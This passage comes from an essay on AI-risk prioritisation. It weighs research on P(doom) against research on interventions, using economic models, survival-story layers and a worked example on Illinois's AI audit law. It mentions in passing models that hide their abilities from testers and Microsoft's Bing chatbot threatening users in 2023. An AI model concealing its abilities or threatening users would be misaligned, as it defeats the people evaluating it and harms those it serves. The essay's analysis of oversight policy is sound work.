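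Carl Shulman, who works on prioritisation, disagreed most strongly. He wrote that he would take robust, widely credible values for P(doom) over billions of dollars for reducing the risk, because such values would help set budgets across causes and would settle whether some interventions are good or bad.

The second reason answers harsimony's challenge well. Suppose a government could speed up the AI developers it trusts so that a hostile rival doesn't beat them to advanced AI. Using invented numbers again, say this would cut a 5% risk of catastrophe from the rival's use of AI by a tenth, but raise the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a tenth. If the accident risk is 2%, the policy removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.2, so it helps. If the accident risk is 20%, the policy adds 2 points and does much more harm than good. The baselines don't cancel because the policy lowers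 one risk and raises the other.

Shulman cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had made a similar point about money. Funders could spend heavily on persuading people and getting developers to coordinate if alignment were very hard, or help careful developers move faster if it weren't. In reply, harsimony suggested that in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would be enough to make everybody very cautious. But that isn't enough to decide what the government should do, because it faces a serious risk whether or not it acts.

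### Starting from the thresholds

Neither side of that exchange named the probability at which a decision should change. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that such thresholds are missing. It contrasts P(doom) with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, where an earlier post had shown that the right governance strategy depends on whether AI arrives before or after about 2030. The questioner wanted similar statements about P(doom) and made up an example: racing to build advanced AI is reasonable if P(doom) is below 2%, a last resort between 2% and 10%, and definitely not reasonable above 10%. The questioner also couldn't tell whether Joseph Carlsmith had changed any of his recommendations when he raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

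Aryeh Englander, a researcher who has worked on mapping the arguments about AI risk, proposes starting at the other end. His procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Decide at which probabilities the decision would change.
2. Collect expert judgements and models to get a plausible range for the probability, which can be very rough at first.
3. If the whole range lies between two thresholds, stop, because more analysis can't change the decision.
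4. Otherwise check whether more analysis is worth its cost. If it is, split the question into parts and investigate only those parts that could move the answer across a threshold.

For example, if someone would act the same way at any probability between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, they have no reason to find out whether the probability is 20% or 60%.

This procedure is sensible, and it shows why the dispute about precision has no general answer. Englander admits that setting the thresholds is much harder than describing the procedure. In the comparison with GiveWell's charities, the threshold was 0.03% or 3% depending on how well the technical project worked. So a funder often can't set a threshold without some research on interventions.

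One large funder did publish its thresholds. In 2022 Beckstead and his colleagues at the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for analysis that changed their minds about AI. They estimated a 15% probability that humanity would lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply) and suffer an existential catastrophe, assuming someone developed AGI by 2070. Moving this estimate to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. They chose these thresholds because crossing one would significantly alter the fund's thinking, and they said that discovering a mistake in their basic views would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

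Those thresholds are about a factor of two away from 15%, and informed people disagree by much more than that. So at least one funder believed that differences within the range of informed estimates mattered. This is only moderate evidence against the premise, because the fund never had to act on its promise. FTX went bankrupt later that year, the team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. The thresholds were also more relevant to how much to focus on AI than to which AI projects to fund.

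Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 in prizes for essays that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk. It received 135 submissions. Open Philanthropy said the worldview it wanted people to challenge informs its AI grantmaking, which again suggests that a funder saw some value in questioning its risk estimates.

Barrett's paper contains a clearer reversal, though it concerns asteroids and nuclear war rather than AI. Barrett compared tracking asteroids and pushing them off course, which would cost $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for all of humanity, which would cost $1.8 trillion. Against asteroids and comets alone, tracking removed about twenty times as much risk per dollar. When Barrett added nuclear war, which could also cause a global famine, storing food removed two or three times as much risk per dollar as tracking, though neither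 measure had changed. A funder could easily make the same mistake with AI by judging an audit law only on how well it prevents loss of control when it would also hinder terrorists.

Barrett also estimated the value of perfect information about both the size of the risks and the effects of the measures in this example, at $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it. The first figure looks too high, because tracking was the better choice in 99.9% of the simulations without nuclear war, so research would almost never have changed the decision. Barrett's formula allows research to have some value even when the best option stays the same, so it is less strict than the definition above.

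### How much to spend altogether

Society also has to decide how much to spend on AI safety in total, and for this decision nothing cancels. The economist Charles Jones works through it in a model that he describes as entirely selfish, because it puts no value on future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a period of ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Money that people spend on safety during those years lowers the chance of extinction, but they can't also consume it. If s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

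s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American government agencies value a life at $10 million, and the average person consumes $56,000 a year, so the value of life is about 180 years of consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend almost 1.8% of GDP.

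This is only a rough calculation, because both the elasticity and the risk depend on how much society spends. In the full model the risk follows a curve:

risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, x is spending, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Each extra dollar removes less than the previous one. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety. His starting guesses are a risk of 1%, half of it removable, and half of the removable part gone after a year's GDP. He then varies one guess at a time:

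| Assumption | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| Money can remove up to 80% | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% | 12.5% |

How much to spend on reducing AI risk depends on how effective the spending is about as much as on the size of the risk. More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget, since society needs less money if the money works very well. But if spending is ineffective enough, the best budget is zero. According to Jones, it is zero if spending a year's GDP removes only a tenth of the removable risk, or if the risk itself is 0.1%. Someone could estimate the risk to be that low and still expect superintelligence. *Some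 economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that studies like Jones's assume misaligned superintelligence will harm humans.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget was zero in 33% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and it averaged 8.1%. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the share of simulations in which the best budget was zero fell to 13%.

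The surveys give an even wider range. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, Jones's equation gives a budget of about 5% of GDP when spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and nothing when it would remove a tenth. If the risk is the AI researchers' median of 10%, the budgets in the same two cases are about 40% and 49%. The exact numbers don't mean much, because neither survey asked about Jones's ten-year period and no society will spend half its income on AI safety. But they suggest that people at the low end of the range need to know how well safety spending works before they can say whether it's worthwhile. People at the high end can be fairly sure that society should spend more, as Jones is. In Stanford GSB (2026), he admits that he can't give the exact number but calls it "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

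In Growiec and Prettner's model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even an extinction risk that seems almost negligible. This supports harsimony's view that small risks are already enough to act on. However, the model estimates the value of eliminating the risk, which no funder can do.

Jones has no data on how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, so he tries almost every value from 0% to 99%. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, one reader asked about the assumed risk reduction per dollar and worried that spending $100 billion a year might make things worse. The reader noted that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's model can't represent spending that increases the risk, because it assumes that more spending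 always lowers it.

### Whether research can pin down the effects

There is good reason to think that the effects of interventions are very uncertain. It's harder to show that they are more uncertain than the level of risk. Estimates of that risk already differ by a factor of 100, and many interventions have no estimates to compare. Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

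Gan also shows how much could depend on that number. The paper models a regulator who promises to keep the chance of permanently losing control of AI below roughly 1% a month, and to delay no milestone in AI development by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. Most of the numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, the last and most capable model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total.

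If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months and the regulator would have to break a promise. If instead the last model were twice as dangerous, researchers would need another 2.9 months to halve the danger once more, and they would still have time. In this model, a mistake about the intervention matters far more than an equally large mistake about the danger. This is partly because Gan assumes that a month of research removes the same proportion of the danger however large the danger is.

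Better evidence of how productive research is would also reduce customers' losses. If a regulator has to plan for the least productive research that the policy can tolerate, customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, a similar policy could reduce that loss to as little as 4.1%. But Gan doesn't explain how anyone would get this evidence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that current models help safety researchers get far more done than they used to, and Gan replies that this isn't a number a regulator can rely on.

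Sometimes it's unclear whether a safety measure would help or harm. *AI Safety* (2024) compares an AI system to a rock climber who is sure to fall eventually. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls from a greater height and would have been better off without it. A safety measure could likewise do harm if it only delays a failure until the system is more powerful. This argument assumes that failure is certain, which is doubtful because many safety measures are meant to prevent it altogether. But if a funder thinks there's a real chance of harm, learning whether the measure helps or harms becomes more valuable. If action B in the earlier example either removed 5% of the risk or added 1%, learning which would raise the expected reduction from 2% to 3%, a gain of one percentage point instead of 0.4.

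Those gains assume a study that is always right, which is why Barrett treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit. In the original example, where B removes 0.2% or 5%, suppose the study is right four times out of five. If it finds 0.2%, there is still one chance in five that B removes 5%. B's expected effect is then 1.16%, which is better than A's 1%, so the funder should pick B whatever the study finds, and the study is worth nothing. It has value only if it is right more than five times out of six. A study that is right nine times out of ten would raise the expected reduction from 2.6% to 2.76%, a gain less than half as large as a perfect study would provide.

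## What intervention research still needs from risk assessment

Any study of an audit law has to start from some account of how AI would cause harm, so intervention research depends on at least some risk assessment. Defenders of broad risk assessment can also argue that it finds problems before anyone has an intervention for them. They can add that researchers who study interventions one at a time can lose sight of the goal, and that governments that wait for proof will act too late.

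### Why an effect depends on the threat

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive AI instead of how it might die. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If either premise is false, humanity survives. They describe four "survival stories", each of which suggests a different response:

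| Survival story | What saves humanity | What people should do if they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Very little about extinction; work on lesser harms such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | AI systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity | Fund alignment research, and perhaps treat AI systems as partners with rights |
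| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fund tools for detecting and disabling them |

Both of the funder's applicants mostly belong in the last row. Someone who expects a technical plateau has little reason to fund either one to prevent extinction, however well it works.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Like Carlsmith, they multiply conditional probabilities, in this case each layer's chance of failing, and they apply the method to several imaginary people's estimates. An "alignment fan" gives the layers, in the order of the table, a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working, which makes the risk 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan" gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for a risk of 47.9%. These risks cover a few thousand years, so the funder can't compare them with a 10% risk this century.

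Now suppose that a grant could add ten percentage points to one layer's chance of working. (This effect is invented.) The alignment fan should spend it on alignment, which would reduce the risk by 4.3 points, compared with 2.7 for a ban. The cultural plateau fan should spend it on a ban, for 6.8 points instead of 6.0. In general:

relative risk reduction = gain in the layer's chance of working ÷ the layer's chance of failing

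Oddly, this means that ten extra points help most in the layer that is already most likely to work. The calculation doesn't require the total risk, which is consistent with the argument for intervention research, but someone still has to estimate the layer's own chance of failing.

Whether some actions raise or lower risk depends on the other layers. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city is spared, people miss their best chance to ban more powerful AI. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity.

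The layers show how much this could matter. Suppose the tool adds ten percentage points to the chance that oversight works but takes ten off the chance of a ban (these numbers are also invented). By the alignment fan's estimates, the risk falls from 21.6% to about 20.3%, while by the cultural plateau fan's it rises from 47.9% to 48.6%. They agree about everything the tool does but disagree about whether anyone should build it. A trial could measure how often the tool catches a dangerous system, but that wouldn't settle their disagreement.

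Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one saves its victims, and a single accident might hardly affect the chance of a ban. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, still worries about a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident, because this would treat the victims as a mere means to help others. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want people to make use of accidents that happen anyway, not to cause them.

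A taxonomy can also miss risks or ways of responding to them. Vredenburgh points out that some risks build up gradually as institutions come to depend on many connected AI systems, much as banks can run down their cash reserves for years before a crisis. Such a system absorbs every shock until it reaches a tipping point, so there may be no early accident that could prompt a ban. She suggests monitoring the system and running stress tests, as central banks do. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow-building risks because it covers a long period. That may be enough to defend the model's probabilities, but its list of responses still doesn't include stress tests.

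Other critics would change the layers themselves. Leonard Dung proposed a future in which well-behaved AI systems keep dangerous ones in check, and Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a fifth story. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If Svarc is right, alignment is more likely to work than they suggest, and by the formula above an extra ten points there would be worth more.

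So an intervention study needs a threat model, and a poor one can reverse its conclusion. This supports research on threat models much more than further research on the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues say that the best strategy depends partly on how much people can change each story's likelihood, which they don't estimate. They also concede in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy perhaps matters more for choosing a strategy than the overall probability. Threat models can also be reused across studies. A good account of how a model comes to hide its abilities would inform a study of audits, a study of the funder's detection method and many others.

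### Problems without an intervention

Researchers can't evaluate an intervention against a risk that no one has noticed. 80,000 Hours claims that macrostrategy researchers have repeatedly been the first to notice important problems, including AI risks other than misalignment. Its examples include Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's early work on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a subject now on Anthropic's agenda. It also credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with helping to start the field of wild animal welfare by asking whether helping wild animals might be an unusually large opportunity to do good.

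80,000 Hours adds that governments and international bodies sometimes listen to risk researchers. After writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office. He contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation and new institutions to govern existential risks.

These examples are fairly good evidence of influence, but influence can do harm, so it doesn't show that research succeeded. 80,000 Hours gives an example that predates macrostrategy as a field. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted imminent global famine. Several governments acted to curb population growth, and many Indian states required people to be sterilised to get water, ration cards or medical care. 80,000 Hours calls the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

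The case also shows what can go wrong if researchers study only the intervention. A careful study in 1970 that took the predicted famine for granted might well have found that sterilisation reduced the number of people who would starve. The mistake was in the prediction, so somebody had to check whether the famine was really coming. Measuring the effect on births more precisely would not have exposed the mistake.

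It's hard to say what would count against macrostrategy's record, because 80,000 Hours picked the successes afterwards and didn't list the failures. A fairer test would take every problem that macrostrategy researchers raised in, say, 2014 and count how many turned out to be real, how many led to an action worth taking, and how many someone else would have raised within a year or two anyway. Biosecurity specialists, for instance, would probably have realised on their own that AI could help design pathogens. If most of the successes were like that, the record would be much less impressive.

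A long list of failures would be less damaging. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, and one important discovery could make up for many dead ends in a field that small. But somebody would have to recognise the discovery, and 80,000 Hours admits that researchers can't easily check their conclusions against reality because the AI systems they theorise about often don't exist yet.

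It also considers whether the more speculative questions should wait until better AI tools can help with them, and argues that some people should look ahead now because nobody knows which risks will turn out to be most urgent. This is a reasonable case for keeping a small search going, but not for most broad risk assessment, because a survey that asks experts to rate known risks is unlikely to find a new one. Finding a problem also doesn't produce a remedy. A company can put AI welfare on its agenda without anyone knowing which of its actions would make an AI system better off.

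### What the effect is measured in

People who concentrate on particular actions can also forget what the actions are for. After a week in Washington, one critic had the impression that many people there work on the details of ready-made legislation without thinking much about what the transition to advanced AI should look like. The critic similarly complained that many technical researchers study narrow features of language models without knowing how their work fits into the larger problem. Much of the work seemed likely to reduce misuse, even though the people most concerned with the overall problem seemed to worry more about accidents.

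Researchers can easily study an intervention without asking whether it would matter, though a week's impressions are weak evidence that the whole field does this. For example, a researcher could compare two audit bills and show that one would get auditors into more companies, but never ask whether the auditors would look for anything important. A better estimate of P(doom) wouldn't correct this mistake. The researcher needs a theory of change that links the bill to a specific outcome, which a good intervention study already includes.

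It's harder to decide which outcome to use. The funder's table measured everything by the probability of existential catastrophe, which follows a rule that Bostrom calls Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, argues against this rule even for people who care mainly about the long-term future. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

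overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for a baseline in which the money or time is wasted. The first part, the existential impact, comes from making survival more likely. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from making the future better or worse if humanity survives.

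The article's main example is a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the value of surviving without this government is 100, its existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5, for a net loss of 4, but someone following maxipok would still choose it.

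Even a much smaller loss could change the funder's decision. Suppose only the largest companies could afford to comply with the audit law, so it left power in slightly fewer hands and made surviving futures 0.1% worse (also an invented number). The campaign raises the chance of the law passing by 2 percentage points, and humanity survives 90% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.18 basis points. That loss would cancel nearly all of the campaign's 0.2 basis points of risk reduction, but a funder who looked only at the probability of catastrophe would miss it.

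Bostrom's defence is that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. If so, the only way to make much difference is to move probability from the bad group to the good one. One reason to expect this split is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it is close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that people might never work out what is good, or might know and not care. For example, an immortal dictator could build endless temples or collect galaxies.

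Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy people living in peace come close to that limit, most futures in which humanity survives will be nearly as good as the best one. The article finds this reason inadequate too. It adds that different groups may divide up the future's resources, which could make the result partly good, and that moral uncertainty makes it hard to defend a sharp division of futures into two kinds.

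A defender of Maxipok can also argue that the effects of most other actions fade over thousands of years. The article responds that people may lock in institutions this century, especially after developing artificial general intelligence. It suggests actions such as adding expiry dates to treaties on digital rights and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

At least for someone who accepts its numbers, the world government example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often real choices look like this. A better method for detecting hidden abilities probably has little effect on whether the survivors live under a dictator, so the two measures may well agree about a grant to develop one. They could easily differ about a law that changes who controls AI.

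This is a strong argument for some macrostrategy, because a funder cannot learn from any amount of research on an audit law how bad a concentration of power would be. It gives little support to surveys about extinction, which estimate P but not K. It also makes intervention research harder, because a researcher would have to estimate an action's effect on the value of the future as well as on the chance of having one, with even less to observe.

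### Waiting for proof

Much of the political debate about evidence concerns marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technology such as search engines. (This is different from the marginal effect of a grant.) If a terrorist with internet access has a 2% chance of making a weapon and one who also has an AI model has a 3% chance, the marginal risk is one percentage point. Separating marginal risk from total risk is useful because a rule that affects only AI models can't remove the other two percentage points. Better screening by the companies that sell biological materials might reduce all three, and would be worth having even if AI added no risk.

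Some people go further and make evidence of marginal risk a condition for new rules. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, took a more moderate position the same year, arguing that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

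Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that this favours whatever is easy to observe. Companies don't disclose everything they know. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot became aggressive and threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded.

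Intervention research can be biased toward actions whose effects are easy to measure. A researcher can count how often a filter blocks a dangerous request, but can't easily count the coups that a treaty prevented. If funders support only actions with measured effects, they will probably favor filters too heavily over treaties.

The evidence also depends on who supplies it. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it didn't list. This is a reason to read the article carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence in public comments to American regulators. It distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options towards a policy they favour, from "honest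 brokers", whose evidence widens them. A campaign that pays for a study of its own law is more likely to get evidence that narrows the options.

Vredenburgh identifies another problem, which applies to marginal risk if regulators assess one decision at a time. She considers the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Each new AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, even if all of them together add a lot. For example, if a hundred releases each carry an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 9.5%, but a regulator who blocks only releases with a risk above 1% would approve them all. Broad assessment is needed to add up the risks.

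Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it can be a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules can produce the missing evidence.

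Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. Governments could make developers register their most advanced systems, pay for independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and record how they would shut a system down. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. The law would also protect whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent assessments, although China, the EU and South Korea had partial requirements.

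A legal duty to keep records may matter more than it seems. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opponent can use the documents in court. When a developer follows this advice, some evidence of danger is never created, rather than just hidden from the government. So a government that waits for developers to document a danger before it requires documentation could wait a very long time.

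To see what such a rule could be worth, suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would do $100 billion of harm. Holding it back would prevent the harm but cost $20 billion. Without more evidence, the regulator should allow the release, because the expected harm is only $10 billion. If an audit revealed whether the model was dangerous, the regulator would hold it back only when it was, which would save $80 billion one time in ten, or $8 billion on average. A study that counted only direct effects would miss this benefit, because the audit doesn't remove any danger by itself.

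But the $8 billion figure depends on the audit always being right and the regulator acting on it. If political pressure leads the regulator to allow every release, the audit is worth nothing. Whether officials would use the evidence is a question for intervention research, and Casper and colleagues don't estimate the answer. They do give a plausible reason for optimism, which is that developers might behave better if the public and the courts could read their records.

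Complying with the rules also takes work. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, since some companies would merely do more paperwork than regulators intended. That seems right for registration, but a thorough outside evaluation takes much more work. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses this problem under the EU's AI Act, whose obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. It calls for scientific methods to help evaluations provide meaningful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on providers.

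Governments can also write rules so that researchers can evaluate them later. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) counts a policy as measurable if it states its objective and identifies a suitable baseline. It warns that a good measurability score isn't evidence that the policy had any effect. Still, without a record of how often developers missed dangerous abilities before an audit law took effect, nobody will know how much the law helped.

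The two sides disagree less about rules that produce evidence than their argument suggests. The 2024 article also called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledge that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

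The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models. A ban could give up large benefits without preventing any harm, while waiting could allow a catastrophe that no later rule can undo. A regulator who requires a measured effect before imposing a ban is still deciding to allow the release in the meantime. The regulator therefore has to compare the two possible mistakes, using a rough estimate of how likely and how bad the harm is.

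### When the next study should be about risk

For these reasons, some risk research is indispensable. More of it could still be a poor use of the next grant, just as a hospital that can't operate without beds may need another nurse more than another bed.

Suppose the funder has $300,000 left for research on models that hide their abilities from testers. If nobody has worked out how or why a model would do this, the funder should probably pay for a threat model first, since a trial of the detection method might test for the wrong behaviour. If there are already three good threat models and no trials, the funder should almost certainly pay for a trial. Trials need threat models in both cases, so the funder can't decide what to fund next from that need alone.

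The same is true of the other reasons for broad work. A funder who has never considered concentration of power may learn more from one macrostrategy essay than from another study of audits, but the tenth essay will probably add much less. A regulator adding up many small risks needs only a rough total. A better estimate is more useful to someone choosing between different risks, because it can change how they rank. Anyone arguing that more risk research is the best next use of effort would have to identify a decision it could change and compare the gain with what the same money could achieve by testing an intervention.

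## What it takes to estimate an intervention's effect

A funder who wants to know what an action would change needs someone to turn a proposal into a number, or at least a range. The work goes roughly in this order, though evaluators often have to go back a step:

1. Specify the action and who would take it.
2. State what would happen without it.
3. Write out the theory of change.
4. Choose outcomes that someone can measure.
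5. Estimate each step.
6. Add the side effects.
7. Count the costs.
8. Test which inputs the answer depends on.

The Illinois audit law is a good example to work through. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Suppose that in January 2026 a campaign had asked a funder for $4 million to help get this law passed. The campaign is imaginary, and so are its numbers:

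| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk of an existential catastrophe from AI | 10% |
| Share of that risk that comes from developers the law covers | 80% |
| Share of the covered risk that audits remove | 2% |
| Rise in the law's chance of passing because of the campaign | 5 percentage points |
| Cost of the campaign | $4 million |

Multiplying the first four gives a risk reduction of 0.8 basis points, so the campaign costs $5 million per basis point. Most of the work in making such an estimate is finding out whether the inputs are even roughly right.

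### The action and who takes it

The effect of the funder's $4 million grant to a particular campaign depends on what the resulting law would make people do, so the evaluator has to read the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't tie the fee to the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report.

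The audit has a narrow scope. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. The auditor checks the developer's compliance, including whether it followed this framework, and assesses its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, and it doesn't let the state stop a release because of the auditor's findings. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

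A law that let the state block releases might remove far more risk but would be harder to pass. The 5 points and the 2% must therefore describe the same law. Campaigners often accept amendments that weaken a bill to get it passed, so an evaluator who combines the weak bill's chance of passing with the strong bill's risk reduction will overestimate the grant's effect.

The 80% also depends on the wording. The audit rule doesn't cover smaller developers, people who steal a model, or foreign developers who don't operate in Illinois. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe, but the incident has to involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight,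 or a model evading control. A gradual loss of human influence with no single incident might not count. Harm from lawful federal government activity wouldn't count either.

### What would have happened anyway

The law might have passed without the campaign, and developers might have hired auditors without the law. The evaluator needs to estimate both.

The 5 percentage points account for the first possibility. They are easy to forget once a law has passed, because campaigners take credit for all of it. If the law had a 60% chance without the campaign and a 65% chance with it, the campaign made the difference in 5 of every 65 cases in which the law passes, so it deserves about a thirteenth of the credit.

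As for the second possibility, California and New York had already passed most of the same rules, but not the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins notes that both states make developers describe how they use outside assessors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's addition as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The 2% should therefore measure only what verification adds, since the frameworks and incident reports would have existed anyway.

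Less than three months after Illinois's governor signed the law, most of the leading American developers voluntarily promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

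Suppose there is a 75% chance that the companies keep their promise for as long as the law would have bound them, and that a voluntary audit removes two thirds as much risk as a required one. Suppose also that the signatories account for all of the covered risk and gain nothing from having two auditors. These assumptions are also invented. On average, the accord would then achieve half of what the law would. The campaign's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.4 basis points, and the cost of a basis point doubles to $10 million, even though neither the campaign nor the law has changed.

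Two thirds could easily be too high. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the wider industry. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, and the auditors report to a committee of each company's board. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to publish at least a redacted report. But the accord's auditors are supposed to check whether a company's controls work, which might matter more than whether it complied with a state law. And Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people expect of companies that never signed them.

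It's also unclear whether the evaluator should subtract the whole effect of the accord. By September the companies already knew that Illinois would require audits from 2028, so promising to have one earlier added less to their obligations than it would have a year before. If the law made the accord more likely, some of the accord's benefit should be credited to the law, and a little of it to the campaign. Nobody has shown that the law had this effect, but an evaluator who treats the accord as independent of the law is assuming that it didn't.

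A funder deciding in January couldn't have known about any of this, but could reasonably have expected that companies under pressure over safety might promise something. If the funder had put a 50% chance on a promise as good as the accord, the expected effect would have been 0.6 basis points.

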